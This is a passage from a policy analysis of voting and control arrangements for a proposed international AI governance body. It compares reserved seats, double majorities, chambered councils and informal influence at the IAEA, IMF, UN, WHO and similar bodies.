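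The allies have more to bargain with than they did in the 1960s, when the United States needed their consent but not their technology. American AI developers now depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Their stronger position could win the allies better terms, but Hadshar and MacAskill note that it could also slow the talks, since Intelsat's founders agreed quickly in part because Europe had little leverage.

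The expected direction of change is less favourable for AI than it was for Intelsat. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States had a reason to settle early and Europe had a reason to accept a temporary American majority. The American share of AI compute is growing, and Hadshar and MacAskill concede that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its dominance to increase. Its partners would also have less reason to trust a promise to renegotiate. Europe could use the 1969 conference to renegotiate because the United States still wanted its participation. If the first members to build AGI gained a lasting military or economic advantage from it, they might no longer need other members' participation.

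## Reserved seats, double majorities and separate chambers

Intelsat and the IMF gave their largest contributors extra votes. Other organisations give every member of a governing council one vote but reserve some of the seats for leading states. Others require a proposal to win two majorities, for example one measured by financial contributions and one by number of states. Both rules make it hard for the other members to ignore the leading states, but they don't let any one of those states decide alone.

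### The IAEA Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its roughly 180 members meet once a year in the General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members it judges "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium and other source materials. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board designates the most advanced member from each area that has none of the ten. These rules currently produce 13 reserved seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, mostly by area.

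Each Board member has one vote. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, and the budget needs two thirds. If all 35 vote, a budget needs 24 votes, so the 13 states with reserved seats can block it together, but they need at least five elected members to pass anything. None of the 13 has a veto. Their advantage is that they are always present, while most other states wait years for a turn. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board, cites Pakistan's 1977 calculation that the average wait was over nine years in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and under six elsewhere.

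India helped write the rule that gave it a seat on the Board. An early draft by eight governments, led by the United States, reserved five seats for the leading contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and India could not expect to be among them. When twelve governments, including India, revised the draft in Washington in 1956, the Indian delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. India proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the group agreed to reserve a seat for the most advanced state in each region without a top-five contributor.

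India then had to lead only South Asia, whereas in a single Asian region it would have had to compete with Japan. The IAEA's historian Fischer records that this formula named no countries, but the negotiators understood who would get the seats. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada would be the top five, and Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia would lead their regions. The technical criterion was drafted to fit these states. Nine of the twelve governments in the room secured more or less permanent seats. The other three, Belgium, Portugal and Czechoslovakia, secured seats every second year under a separate provision that named them, along with Poland, as producers of source materials.

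### Who judges technical standing

The outgoing Board, which includes the states already in the reserved seats, decides which states are most advanced. In 1969 the United States itself called the holders of the reserved seats de facto permanent members. More recently, Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

A newcomer with an obvious claim can still get a reserved seat. China joined the IAEA in 1984, and the Board recommended an extra reserved seat for it unanimously and without discussion. China took its seat that year, although the amendment did not take effect until 1990. The extra seat took nothing from any existing member. By contrast, members had been arguing over the number of elected seats since 1977, and every proposal changed the balance between regions.

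Of the states that expected a continuous seat in 1956, only South Africa had lost it by the 1990s, for political rather than technical reasons. IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), a General Conference resolution, asked the Board to review South Africa's place because of apartheid. South Africa replied in IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) that the Board could lawfully consider only nuclear technology, source materials and location. In June 1977 the Board nevertheless chose Egypt as the most advanced state in Africa, by 19 votes to 13 with one abstention. Fischer notes that Egypt had a very modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, after apartheid had ended and with Egypt's agreement.

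South Africa had the better reading of the text, but this did not protect it, because governments voted on who met the criterion. By contrast, the Board has so far kept Russia among the states it designates as most advanced, most recently in June 2026 for the coming year. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's conduct towards another member unacceptable but acknowledged that the decision followed the Statute.

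Members have tried to replace this judgement with a measurement. In 1988 a working group tested six factors for sharing out the seats: the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, source materials and financial contributions. It concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group set up in 1995 found fair agreement on the criteria but none on how to weight them. An AI body that reserved seats for the most advanced states would have to weigh compute against the quality of models and research, and its members would probably fail to agree on the weights too.

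### Labour, aviation and shipping

Three older or comparable bodies also reserve seats for leading states, but they give the decision to different judges.

| Body | Seats for the leading group | Criterion | Who judges, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 13 of 35 | Most advanced in atomic technology, worldwide or in an area | The outgoing Board, every year |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) Governing Body | 10 of 28 government seats | Chief industrial importance | The Governing Body, when the need arises |
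| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Council | 11 of 36 | Chief importance in air transport | All members by secret ballot, every three years |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) Council | 10 of 40 | Largest interest in providing shipping services | All members by secret ballot, every two years |

ICAO has a group of seats for the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the IMO has one for the states with the largest interest in seaborne trade. On the ILO's Governing Body, governments hold half of the votes, and employers and workers hold the other half.

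The ILO's first list of eight leading industrial states, drawn up in 1919, left out India. India complained to the Council of the League of Nations, which then had the final say, and the Council added it to the list in 1922. The dispute was partly about whether to measure a country's industry in total or per head. India, with its large population, did much better on totals. Belgium and Canada were also on the 1922 list, but neither is among today's ten, which include Brazil and China. The ILO's constitution now requires an impartial committee to consider which states belong on the list before the Governing Body decides, and allows an appeal to the full membership.

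At ICAO and the IMO, a state must both meet the criterion and win an election. China moved into ICAO's leading group in 2004. After invading Ukraine, Russia failed to win re-election to ICAO's Council in 2022 and to the IMO's in 2023, although it still had the world's largest airspace and a substantial merchant fleet. Because the whole membership votes in both bodies, Russia lost its seats over the same dispute that led to a statement of protest at the IAEA.

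Neither method is clearly better. A council that chooses its own leading members is likely to keep them even after they have fallen behind or broken the rules. The full membership can vote out a state for misconduct, but it may also exclude one whose cooperation the body needs. Losing a council seat does not always drive a state out, since Russia remained a member of both ICAO and the IMO after losing its seats. But a compute-rich state that joined an AI body in return for a seat might leave if it lost that seat.

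Courts can also rule on the criterion if the treaty is precise enough. In 1959 the IMO, then called IMCO, set up a safety committee in which at least eight of the fourteen seats had to go to the largest ship-owning nations. Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth by registered tonnage, but the other members elected neither. Critics of the two countries' claims argued that most of their ships belonged to foreigners who had registered them there for convenience. In 1960 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the test and that the members had no discretion to ignore it. The members then elected a new committee that included both countries.

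A state that hosts foreign-owned data centres could end up in Liberia's position. If a treaty reserved seats for the states with the most compute without specifying whether to count it by location or ownership, a court might have to decide. A precise definition would avoid this, but it would also leave a council less able to use its judgement when the measure stops reflecting who leads the field.

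### Two majorities at once

A reserved seat gives a state one vote on a council, while a double majority adds a separate count in which the leading states, or the contributors, carry more weight.

| Body | First requirement | Second requirement | Formal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Environment Facility (GEF) Council | 60 percent of participating states | 60 percent of total contributions | Practically unknown |
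| Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund | Two thirds of members voting | A majority of the developed and a majority of the developing members voting | Practically unknown |
| Council of the European Union | 55 percent of member states | 65 percent of the EU's population | Routine |

The GEF, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a World Bank pilot programme. Developing countries wanted more democratic decisions, and according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), the restructuring of March 1994 replaced the Bank's weighted voting. Donors did not accept equal votes. Under the compromise, the states that supply most of the money can block a decision, and so can a large enough number of states that supply none. No single donor has provided the 40 percent of contributions needed for a veto.

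According to BES-Net's *69th GEF Council Meeting* (2025), the GEF Council decides by consensus and has 32 members: 14 from developed countries, 16 from developing countries and two from economies in transition. Most members represent groups of states. If the Council held a formal vote, a member could cast the votes of each state in its group separately, so a small state that disagreed with the rest of its group could still have its own vote counted. An IMF director has to cast all of the group's votes together.

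The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the Montreal Protocol requires. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developed countries, which finance the Fund, and seven from developing countries. If all fourteen vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Because the seats are divided equally, any ten votes already include at least three from each group, so the group requirement changes the result only when all seven members of one group and exactly three of the other vote in favour.

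The Protocol has moved from one kind of double majority to another for decisions that tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. These decisions bind every party without fresh ratification. Under the original text of 1987, they needed two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users the most weight. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries, as part of the bargain that created the Fund and persuaded China and India to join. The two countries' existing share of consumption would have given them little control under the old test, but their future consumption mattered more.

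The EU Council uses its double majority much more often. Most laws need the agreement of at least 15 of the 27 governments, and those governments must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The minimum rises to 20 governments when the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. Forethought gives this range as 55 to 72 percent of states. Tax and most foreign policy decisions still need unanimity. Ministers vote on laws regularly and in public, and most laws pass without any government voting against them.

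The EU rule also prevents a few large states from blocking a law by population alone. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so the other states cannot reach the required 65 percent without at least one of them. But a blocking minority must include at least four governments, so the law still passes if only those three object.

### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for it, but the United States and several other industrial countries did not join. They objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of technology and a Council in which they could lose votes on matters that affected their mining companies. In 1994 governments negotiated an agreement that rewrote these parts of the Convention before the Authority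 began work.

The new Council has 36 members. Four come from the largest consumers or importers of the minerals, four from the largest investors in seabed mining and four from the main exporters that mine the same minerals on land. Six represent developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked and island states, and the remaining eighteen are chosen to balance the regions. One of the four consumer seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, if that state wants it. Like the IAEA's formula, this rule describes a particular country without naming it. That country is the United States, which has never taken the seat.

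Each of the first three groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries in the other two form a fourth. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance generally needs two thirds of those voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. A chamber can let a decision pass by abstaining, although Forethought describes the system as one in which all four blocs must vote in favour. In a chamber of four, three states can block a proposal that the other 33 members support, but no state can do so alone. A few subjects, including how to share mining revenue, require consensus.

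The rule is reversed for mining applications. If the Authority's technical commission recommends approval, the Council must approve unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to refuse, so a deadlock results in approval. An AI body that licensed large training runs this way would also approve them by default when its council was divided. Its founders would therefore need to decide what should follow a failed vote before giving any group the power to make a vote fail.

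Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries joined after the 1994 agreement. The chambers probably helped, but the same agreement also removed the production limits and the compulsory transfers of technology, so it is impossible to say how much the voting rule contributed. The United States signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. The US government had accepted chambers in place of weighted votes, which weakens Forethought's tentative suggestion that the country stayed out because the members refused weighted votes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, outside the Authority, which suggests that a state with a good alternative to joining may decline even a seat designed for it.

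### A double majority in the five-state body

In the AI body used earlier as an example, State A has 70 votes, B has 15, and C, D and E have 5 each. Under a simple majority of votes, A decides everything. Suppose a decision also needs the support of three of the five states. A proposal then passes if A and at least two others vote for it. The number of ways to choose these partners is

C(4,2) + C(4,3) + C(4,4) = 6 + 4 + 1 = 11

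State A is critical in all 11 winning coalitions, because the other four states have only 30 votes between them. Each of the others is critical only when A has exactly two partners and it is one of them, which happens three times. The counts add up to 11 + 4 × 3 = 23. A state's normalised Banzhaf index is its share of this total, so A's is 11/23 and every other state's is 3/23.

| Rule | Winning coalitions out of 32 | A's share of power | B's share | Share of each of C, D and E |
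|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes | 16 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 85 votes | 9 | 47% | 37% | 5% |
| More than half the votes and three states | 11 | 48% | 13% | 13% |
| The same, or any four states | 12 | 38% | 15% | 15% |

State A keeps its veto under the double majority but can no longer act alone. Compared with a threshold of 85 votes, the double majority leaves A's share of power almost unchanged, but proposals pass more often and the small states gain power at B's expense. At 85 votes, A needs either B or all three small states. Under the double majority, A needs any two other states, so B's extra votes give it no advantage over a small state. A and the small states would have reason to prefer the double majority, and B would have reason to resist it. In a real negotiation, China would be in a position similar to B's.

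The last row applies the idea behind the EU's blocking rule by letting any four states pass a proposal. A then cannot block a proposal that all the others support, and its share falls to 10/26. Proposals also pass slightly more often. This rule is better for the other four states if A will accept it, but a state that demanded a veto as a condition of joining would not.

### Deadlock, groupings and recruits

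Every extra requirement gives opponents another way to block a proposal. Adding a count of states to a simple majority of votes reduces the winning coalitions in the example from 16 to 11. With four chambers, the effect can be larger. If a majority in each chamber opposed one proposal in ten, independently of the others, only 66 percent of proposals (0.9⁴) would avoid a veto, and those would still have to win the overall vote. In practice, chambers often object to the same proposals, so more would avoid a veto, but this overlap may be limited because chambers are created to separate members with different interests.

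Reserving seats for groups also requires deciding which states belong to each group. A state's area determines whether it can compete for most elected seats on the IAEA's Board, and none of the eight areas has to accept a state that wants to join. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried to join one for more than thirty years. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced it would run against the Philippines for a seat in the Far East group, and the group admitted it after intensive talks. Mayhew counts twelve IAEA members that still belong to no area and so cannot be elected to the Board.

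The same boundaries have helped to stall an enlargement of the Board from 35 to 43 seats, which members approved in 1999. The amendment takes effect only if two thirds of members accept it and 90 percent of those voting confirm a list that assigns every member to an area. Arab states objected to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. By 2025 only 68 members had accepted the amendment, and the number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 as membership grew. The share of members with a seat on the Board has fallen from 38 percent in 1957 to about 19 percent.

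Groups based on wealth or technology are no easier to define. The Montreal Protocol still classifies China and South Korea as developing countries because of their status and low consumption per person when the rules began. An AI body that required separate majorities of compute-rich and other states would have to decide where to put China, which has far less compute than the United States but far more than almost anyone else. China could block a majority in a compute-rich group made up of only itself and the United States, or lead the opposition in the larger group. Both governments would argue over the definition with these effects in mind.

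When each state counts equally, a member can gain power by bringing in friendly states. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, both part of its own territory, and so had three votes in the General Assembly. Both sides of the whaling dispute have encouraged sympathetic countries to join the International Whaling Commission, including some with no whaling industry. In the five-state body, A could bring in four loyal allies that had no compute. A and its allies would then be five of the nine states, a majority, and could pass anything without B, C, D or E.

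Recruiting allies as new members gives a state control only if it already controls the other count. Small states could recruit a hundred allies without compute and still fall short of half the compute-weighted votes. Founders can reduce the danger of such recruitment by requiring a double majority to admit new members, or by giving a new member's vote full effect only after some years. Both measures make the body harder to join or less attractive to new members, which is a drawback if it eventually needs every state that might build dangerous AI to join.

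### Matching the rule to the decision

A body can use different voting rules for different decisions. A double majority suits technical standards best, because a standard works only if the leading states follow it and the others accept it as fair. The Montreal Protocol has such a rule for tightening its limits, and its parties have tightened them several times, each time by consensus. At ICAO, two thirds of the Council can adopt a technical standard, but a country that cannot comply may notify ICAO of the difference and follow its own practice. Such opt-outs do little harm when other countries' pilots and regulators can plan around the difference. They would defeat a limit on dangerous AI if the states building it opted out.

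A state's own vote should not be able to block a finding that it has broken the rules. At the IAEA, inspectors report possible violations to the director general, who passes them to the Board, and a simple majority of those voting can find a state in breach. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it. The Board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where both countries can veto sanctions, so a great power can still prevent enforcement after the Board has made a finding.

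The five-state body's double majority would fail here, because A could veto any finding about itself. It would work better to give every state except the accused one vote, so that three of the other four could find A in breach. With so few states, A might reasonably fear that rivals would use this rule to harass it. Requiring the inspectors to report evidence of a violation before a vote would give A some protection without giving it a veto.

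The case for weighting votes by contribution is stronger for budgets. States that pay most of the money should not have to finance whatever the others vote for, and states that pay little need protection from a budget that serves only the donors. The GEF's double 60 percent majority protects both groups. But a large contributor could use its blocking power to deny funds to an inspectorate that had begun to cause it trouble. The EU limits this pressure by letting spending continue month by month at roughly the previous year's level when its institutions fail to agree on a budget. Under a similar rule, a compute-rich state could block increases in an AI inspectorate's budget but could not close the inspectorate by voting no.

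## Control through staff, money and agendas

Even if an inspectorate's budget is guaranteed, a large contributor can pay late, supply most of the inspectors, or privately agree with the director on which cases the council will see. This informal control seldom appears in voting records. The political scientist Randall Stone developed the main theory of how it works.

### The exchange behind informal control

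Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes a bargain between strong and weak states. Weaker members hold a larger share of the formal votes than their power would suggest, which gives them a real say in ordinary times. In return, a leading state may take temporary control when its vital interests are at stake, for example by lobbying the organisation's head or reshaping a proposal before the vote. States rarely write this bargain down. Weaker members accept it to keep the leading state, which has good alternatives to the organisation, from leaving.

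A hypothetical example shows when the bargain is stable. Suppose a weaker member gains 10 from each decision made under the normal rules and loses 20 from each decision the leading state overrides. The leading state gains 6 from a normal decision and 10 from an override. One decision in ten affects the leading state's vital interests. Without an override, it would lose each of these decisions, and each loss would be worth −30 to it. Leaving is worth 4 to the weaker member and 5 to the leading state.

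| Decisions the leading state overrides | Average value to the weaker member | Average value to the leading state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 2.4 | The leading state leaves |
| 10 percent | 7.0 | 6.4 | Both stay |
| 30 percent | 1.0 | 7.2 | The weaker member leaves |

The weaker member stays partly because of its extra votes. If it had fewer votes, and normal decisions were worth only 6 to it, overrides in 10 percent of cases would reduce its average to 3.4, and it would leave. The leading state is also constantly tempted to override too often, because it does better with overrides in 30 percent of cases than in 10 percent, as long as the others stay.

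Stone argues that overriding must therefore harm the leading state enough, usually through bad publicity, to remain rare, but not so much that the state loses interest in the organisation. Members also need common long-term aims. The IMF's main shareholders broadly agree on how it should lend and argue mostly about exceptions, so they can leave much to its staff. Conflicts over trade last longer, and governments have given the World Trade Organization (WTO) much less discretion. The design of a body also matters, because an executive with wide discretion is easy to lobby in private, whereas judges have to give legal reasons for their decisions.

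If a leading state declines and its outside options weaken, it needs to show more restraint to keep the organisation legitimate, but it may also want to intervene more often. Stone sees striking evidence that intervening too often has already damaged the legitimacy of the IMF and the WTO. The number of members that leave is a poor measure of this damage, at least at the IMF, because its borrowers have few alternatives.

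### Easier loans for friends

The IMF is a good test of the theory because the United States cannot veto its lending decisions. If Stone is right, American influence should lighten loan conditions only for countries that matter to the United States, and only when those countries urgently need the money.

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) studied programmes in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. It counted how many of 19 categories of conditions, such as limits on deficits or foreign debt, applied at each review. Countries that received US aid were 39 percent more likely to have a programme approved, while aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference. Among financially vulnerable countries with capable governments, an increase of one standard deviation in US aid reduced the number of categories by a third. Aid recipients under little financial pressure got no such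 reduction, and some faced more conditions. This pattern is more convincing evidence of US influence than a simple link between aid and easy terms, because a hidden difference between countries could explain it only if that difference mattered only in emergencies.

*Independent Actor or Agent?* (Dreher and Jensen, 2007) examined 206 letters of intent, in which 38 governments promised policies to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in return for loans between 1997 and 2003. Closer allies of the United States, as measured by votes in the UN General Assembly, had fewer conditions on their loans.

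Other scholars doubt that the United States dominates the Fund. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, measured closeness between countries by shared treaties and shared memberships of international organisations instead of UN votes. They found mixed evidence of American influence, and in some of their models countries further from the United States were more likely to start a programme. Average closeness to the Fund's five leading shareholders often explained lending just as well as closeness to the United States alone did.

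This criticism weakens Dreher and Jensen's results more than Stone's, which depend on aid rather than UN votes. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed the quantitative research and found outside influence at every stage of lending, so some favouritism seems well established. It is less certain that Washington could obtain such favouritism against the wishes of Japan and the large European shareholders.

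### Aid for votes

A rich state can also reward other members for their votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses data from 1946 to 2001 to compare the US aid each developing country received while it was an elected Council member with the aid it received in other years. The paper also sorts the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council.

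| Years on the Council | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +59% (about $16 million a year) | +8% (about $1 million) |
| Years with the most press coverage | nearly +170% (about $45 million) | +53% (about $8 million) |
| Years with the least press coverage | no significant change | no significant change |

UN aid rose by a statistically significant amount in newsworthy years, but the average increase is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. US aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country won its seat, and it fell back after the country left. A gradual rise in the country's importance would not produce this pattern.

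Elected members of the UN Security Council also get easier terms from the IMF. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) analysed up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions on their loans, or roughly two and a half fewer out of eight.

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) added records of members' votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Elected members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received 42 percent more US aid and 51 percent larger IMF loans. Members that opposed it at least once received no significant increase in either. The United States rewarded friendly countries with its own aid and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where Congress and voters were less likely to notice.

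Nobody can observe how these governments would have voted without the money, so the United States may have paid for some votes it would have had anyway. Money may also help states win seats. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states giving more aid are more likely to win election.

### Senior posts

International officials are supposed to serve the organisation, not their home governments. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* cites a General Assembly rule that, in general, no one should succeed a fellow national in a senior UN post. In practice, several departments have each been led for years by nationals of one permanent member of the Security Council. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) lists peacekeeping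 under France, political affairs under the United States, counter-terrorism under Russia and humanitarian affairs under the United Kingdom.

*Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) traced the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over about sixty years. Small, rich democracies, such as the Nordic countries, were the most over-represented. States tended to hold more senior posts if they were democracies, invested more in diplomacy, or had more economic or military power. National shares changed slowly. American influence had declined, partly because the United States had drifted away from the views of its early allies, but the Secretariat was still more pro-American than the world as a whole.

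Counts of staff by nationality do not show how people use their posts. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, offers some evidence that the nationality of an agency's head affects where its aid goes. Every head of UNICEF from 1947 until Kuziemko and Werker's study was American, and it was the only large UN aid agency whose aid to elected Council members rose significantly, by 63 percent, in newsworthy years. This does not prove that its head favoured those countries, because donors earmark some of UNICEF's money for particular projects.

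### Earmarked money and unpaid dues

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives every member one vote, but members' assessed dues have recently supplied less than a fifth of its funds. The rest comes from voluntary contributions, most of which donors earmark for specific purposes. One of the largest donors, the Gates Foundation, is not a state and has no vote. In 2018 and 2019, polio eradication took about a quarter of WHO's spending, largely because donors were willing to pay for it. The members had voted to eradicate polio, but donors had a great deal of influence over how much money that goal received compared with others.

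In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages until dues covered half of its core budget. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and eliminated more than a fifth of its posts. The other members approved a 20 percent increase in dues, which replaced only part of the loss. A contributor's departure can thus reshape an organisation in which it had one vote among 194, though the United States also gave up its say in WHO's later decisions.

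A state that remains a member can win concessions by withholding its dues. In 1999 the US Congress offered to pay $926 million in overdue UN contributions on several conditions, including a cut in the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent. The General Assembly agreed to the cut in December 2000, after the businessman Ted Turner offered $34 million to cover the first year's gap. Under the UN Charter, a state that owes two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but unpaid dues do not affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

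### Drafting, chairing and consulting

Votes matter less when one side controls what is put to a vote. The IMF's managing director chairs the Executive Board and brings it finished loan agreements, which the directors cannot amend and almost always approve. Stone's interviews show how the United States influences these agreements before the board sees them. The Fund does not show directors its negotiators' confidential briefs, yet the American director routinely met the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. Senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of the rescues of Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea.

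The United States thus has more influence than its 17 percent of the votes implies, much as an active minority shareholder can control a company whose other owners pay little attention. It has more diplomats and better information than other members, and the Fund's headquarters are in Washington. Copelovitch and Powers caution, however, that before a crisis reaches the Fund, the other members often want the United States to do more by itself, so its ability to act alone may weaken its position inside the Fund.

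On the Security Council, France, the United Kingdom and the United States draft most resolutions about particular countries. Elected members often see a text only after these three have agreed on it, when changes are hard to make. Researchers have measured the effects of drafting and consultation less well than those of aid, because proposals that nobody made leave no record. Smaller states can also use informal access. Stone cites research by Morrison showing that the World Bank used to favour developing countries that sat on its board, and that reforms reduced this favouritism.

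### Evaluators, access and hosting in AI

An AI body would face the same pressures, and some would be stronger, because a few states and firms control resources it would need. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and many of them work for AI companies or for government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The result may well be right, but China has an obvious reason to distrust findings from an agency of the US Commerce Department. China would probably also distrust findings from the agency's experts if they were on loan to an international body, and the United States would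 react similarly to Chinese evaluators.

Joint testing only partly addresses this problem, because whoever leads a test still has a large say in what counts as passing. In July 2025, members of a network of national AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity.

Evaluators also need access to the models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they had voluntarily let CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute examine their systems, including safeguards that the public could not see. An international body that relied on similar voluntary agreements would have to accept the companies' terms, as METR did when it let Anthropic redact its findings. The companies know how they trained their models, what their unreleased models can do and which incidents they have not disclosed. Their home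 government can use its laws or private contacts to learn some of this, much as the American director at the IMF learned about negotiations that other directors could not follow.

The body would also need compute for its tests. If it rented this from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, it would be a customer of firms that develop leading models or have invested in the companies that do. That could weaken its independence, though this is an inference from incentives, since no international AI inspectorate exists yet. Owning enough hardware to run its own tests would be a sensible precaution and would cost far less than training a leading model.

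Governments are already competing to host AI institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. An independent chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads the writing, and about thirty countries nominated advisers, which limits the UK's influence over the report. China has proposed Shanghai as the headquarters of its World AI Cooperation Organization. Hosting a secretariat makes it easier for a government to meet the staff and place its own nationals among them, though it does not guarantee control.

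States with a lot of compute could also buy votes by offering cheap access to models or data centres. Kuziemko and Werker's figure of $45 million a year for an elected Council member is far less than the cost of a large AI data centre. If a similar price applied in an AI body, a rich state could afford to influence many members at once.

In the model by Malis and colleagues, expertise limits a secretariat's bias, so the body can protect itself by employing its own experts. Experts on loan would not give the same protection if their governments still paid them and decided their next jobs.

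### Equal votes and hidden control

States can have equal votes in an institution but very unequal control over it. If an AI body gave each state one vote but took its evaluators, models and compute from the United States, people could learn little from its charter about who controlled it. Outsiders might also trust its findings more than they should.

Written voting weights could make this control visible. If a charter gives a state 30 percent of the votes, the other members know how much voting power they have conceded. They can choose a decision threshold that stops the state from acting alone and object when it goes beyond its written rights. This fits Stone's conclusion that informal rules mainly serve powerful states and formal rules mainly protect weak ones.

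The IMF is a difficult case for this argument because the United States has both the largest share of the votes and the most informal influence. A leading state will probably accept extra votes and keep its private access too. Written voting weights are likely to limit that state's control only if the body also restricts informal channels, for example by publishing who pays each expert, which governments saw a draft early and what a company removed from a report.

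Written privileges can also outlast the power that justified them, as the British and French vetoes have. Informal arrangements can change much faster. The G7, a club of rich democracies, long set much of the IMF's agenda. During the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and its partners turned to the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, without having to amend a treaty. A speaker at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, said that binding institutions may preserve leading states' influence after they decline, while flexible agreements let them renegotiate when circumstances change.

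However, a country's informal influence does not always fade when its power declines. Novosad and Werker found that national control of senior UN posts was remarkably persistent. Because no document mentions this kind of privilege, no review clause can remove it, whereas written voting weights can be given an expiry date.

An AI body could also write a limited right to override into its rules. For instance, a state might be allowed to delay an inspection for 30 days if it did so publicly and gave reasons. The publicity would discourage overuse, as Stone's bargain requires. But a compute-rich state would have little reason to use the public procedure if it could get the same delay by calling the director privately, so the rule would work only if the director had no authority to grant delays.

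## Equal votes, weighted votes and legitimacy

Voting weights set out openly in a body's rules show who controls it, but members with fewer votes still need a reason to accept those weights. Defenders of sovereign equality would give every state one vote. Others would give more votes to the states that pay for decisions and must carry them out, or would allocate votes by population.

### One state, one vote

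Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Under this principle, a treaty binds only the states that accept it, but states need not have equal votes. The same Charter gives five states a veto, and a state that agrees to weighted votes when it joins the IMF is exercising its sovereignty. Supporters of equal votes therefore need other arguments.

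The best argument for equal votes is that they protect against domination. A small state whose votes never matter depends on the goodwill of larger ones, even when they treat it well. With equal votes, weak states can at least combine to outvote strong ones. This matters more for AI than for many other subjects, because most states will live with the effects of systems that they neither build nor regulate. A country can escape a development bank's decisions by leaving the bank, but a country that leaves an AI body is still exposed to job losses, cyberattacks or accidents caused by AI from elsewhere. Equal votes also need no formula, so members don't have to count compute or renegotiate weights.

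Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion. If each country has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu has over 100,000 times the formal weight of a citizen of India. The 97 least populous of the UN's 193 members form a majority but have less than 5 percent of the world's people. Anyone concerned about domination should also be concerned about a binding decision by those 97 governments.

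The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg (2004) objected that states paying 0.001 percent of the UN's budget have the same vote in the General Assembly as China or the United States. He called the Assembly essentially powerless and proposed letting it make binding decisions in defined areas under weighted voting. Large states can tolerate equal votes in the Assembly partly because most of its resolutions are only recommendations. They would have much more to lose from equal votes in an AI body that could order them to stop training a model.

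### Votes for those who pay and act

One argument for weighting votes by contribution is that states should share responsibility for the measures they vote for. Under equal voting, if one state supplies most of the money or has to make most of the changes, the others can vote for measures they won't have to fund or carry out. Another is that rules need the support of leading states to work. A limit on training large AI models would achieve little if the United States refused to apply it, and a body whose orders leading states ignore soon loses its authority over other states.

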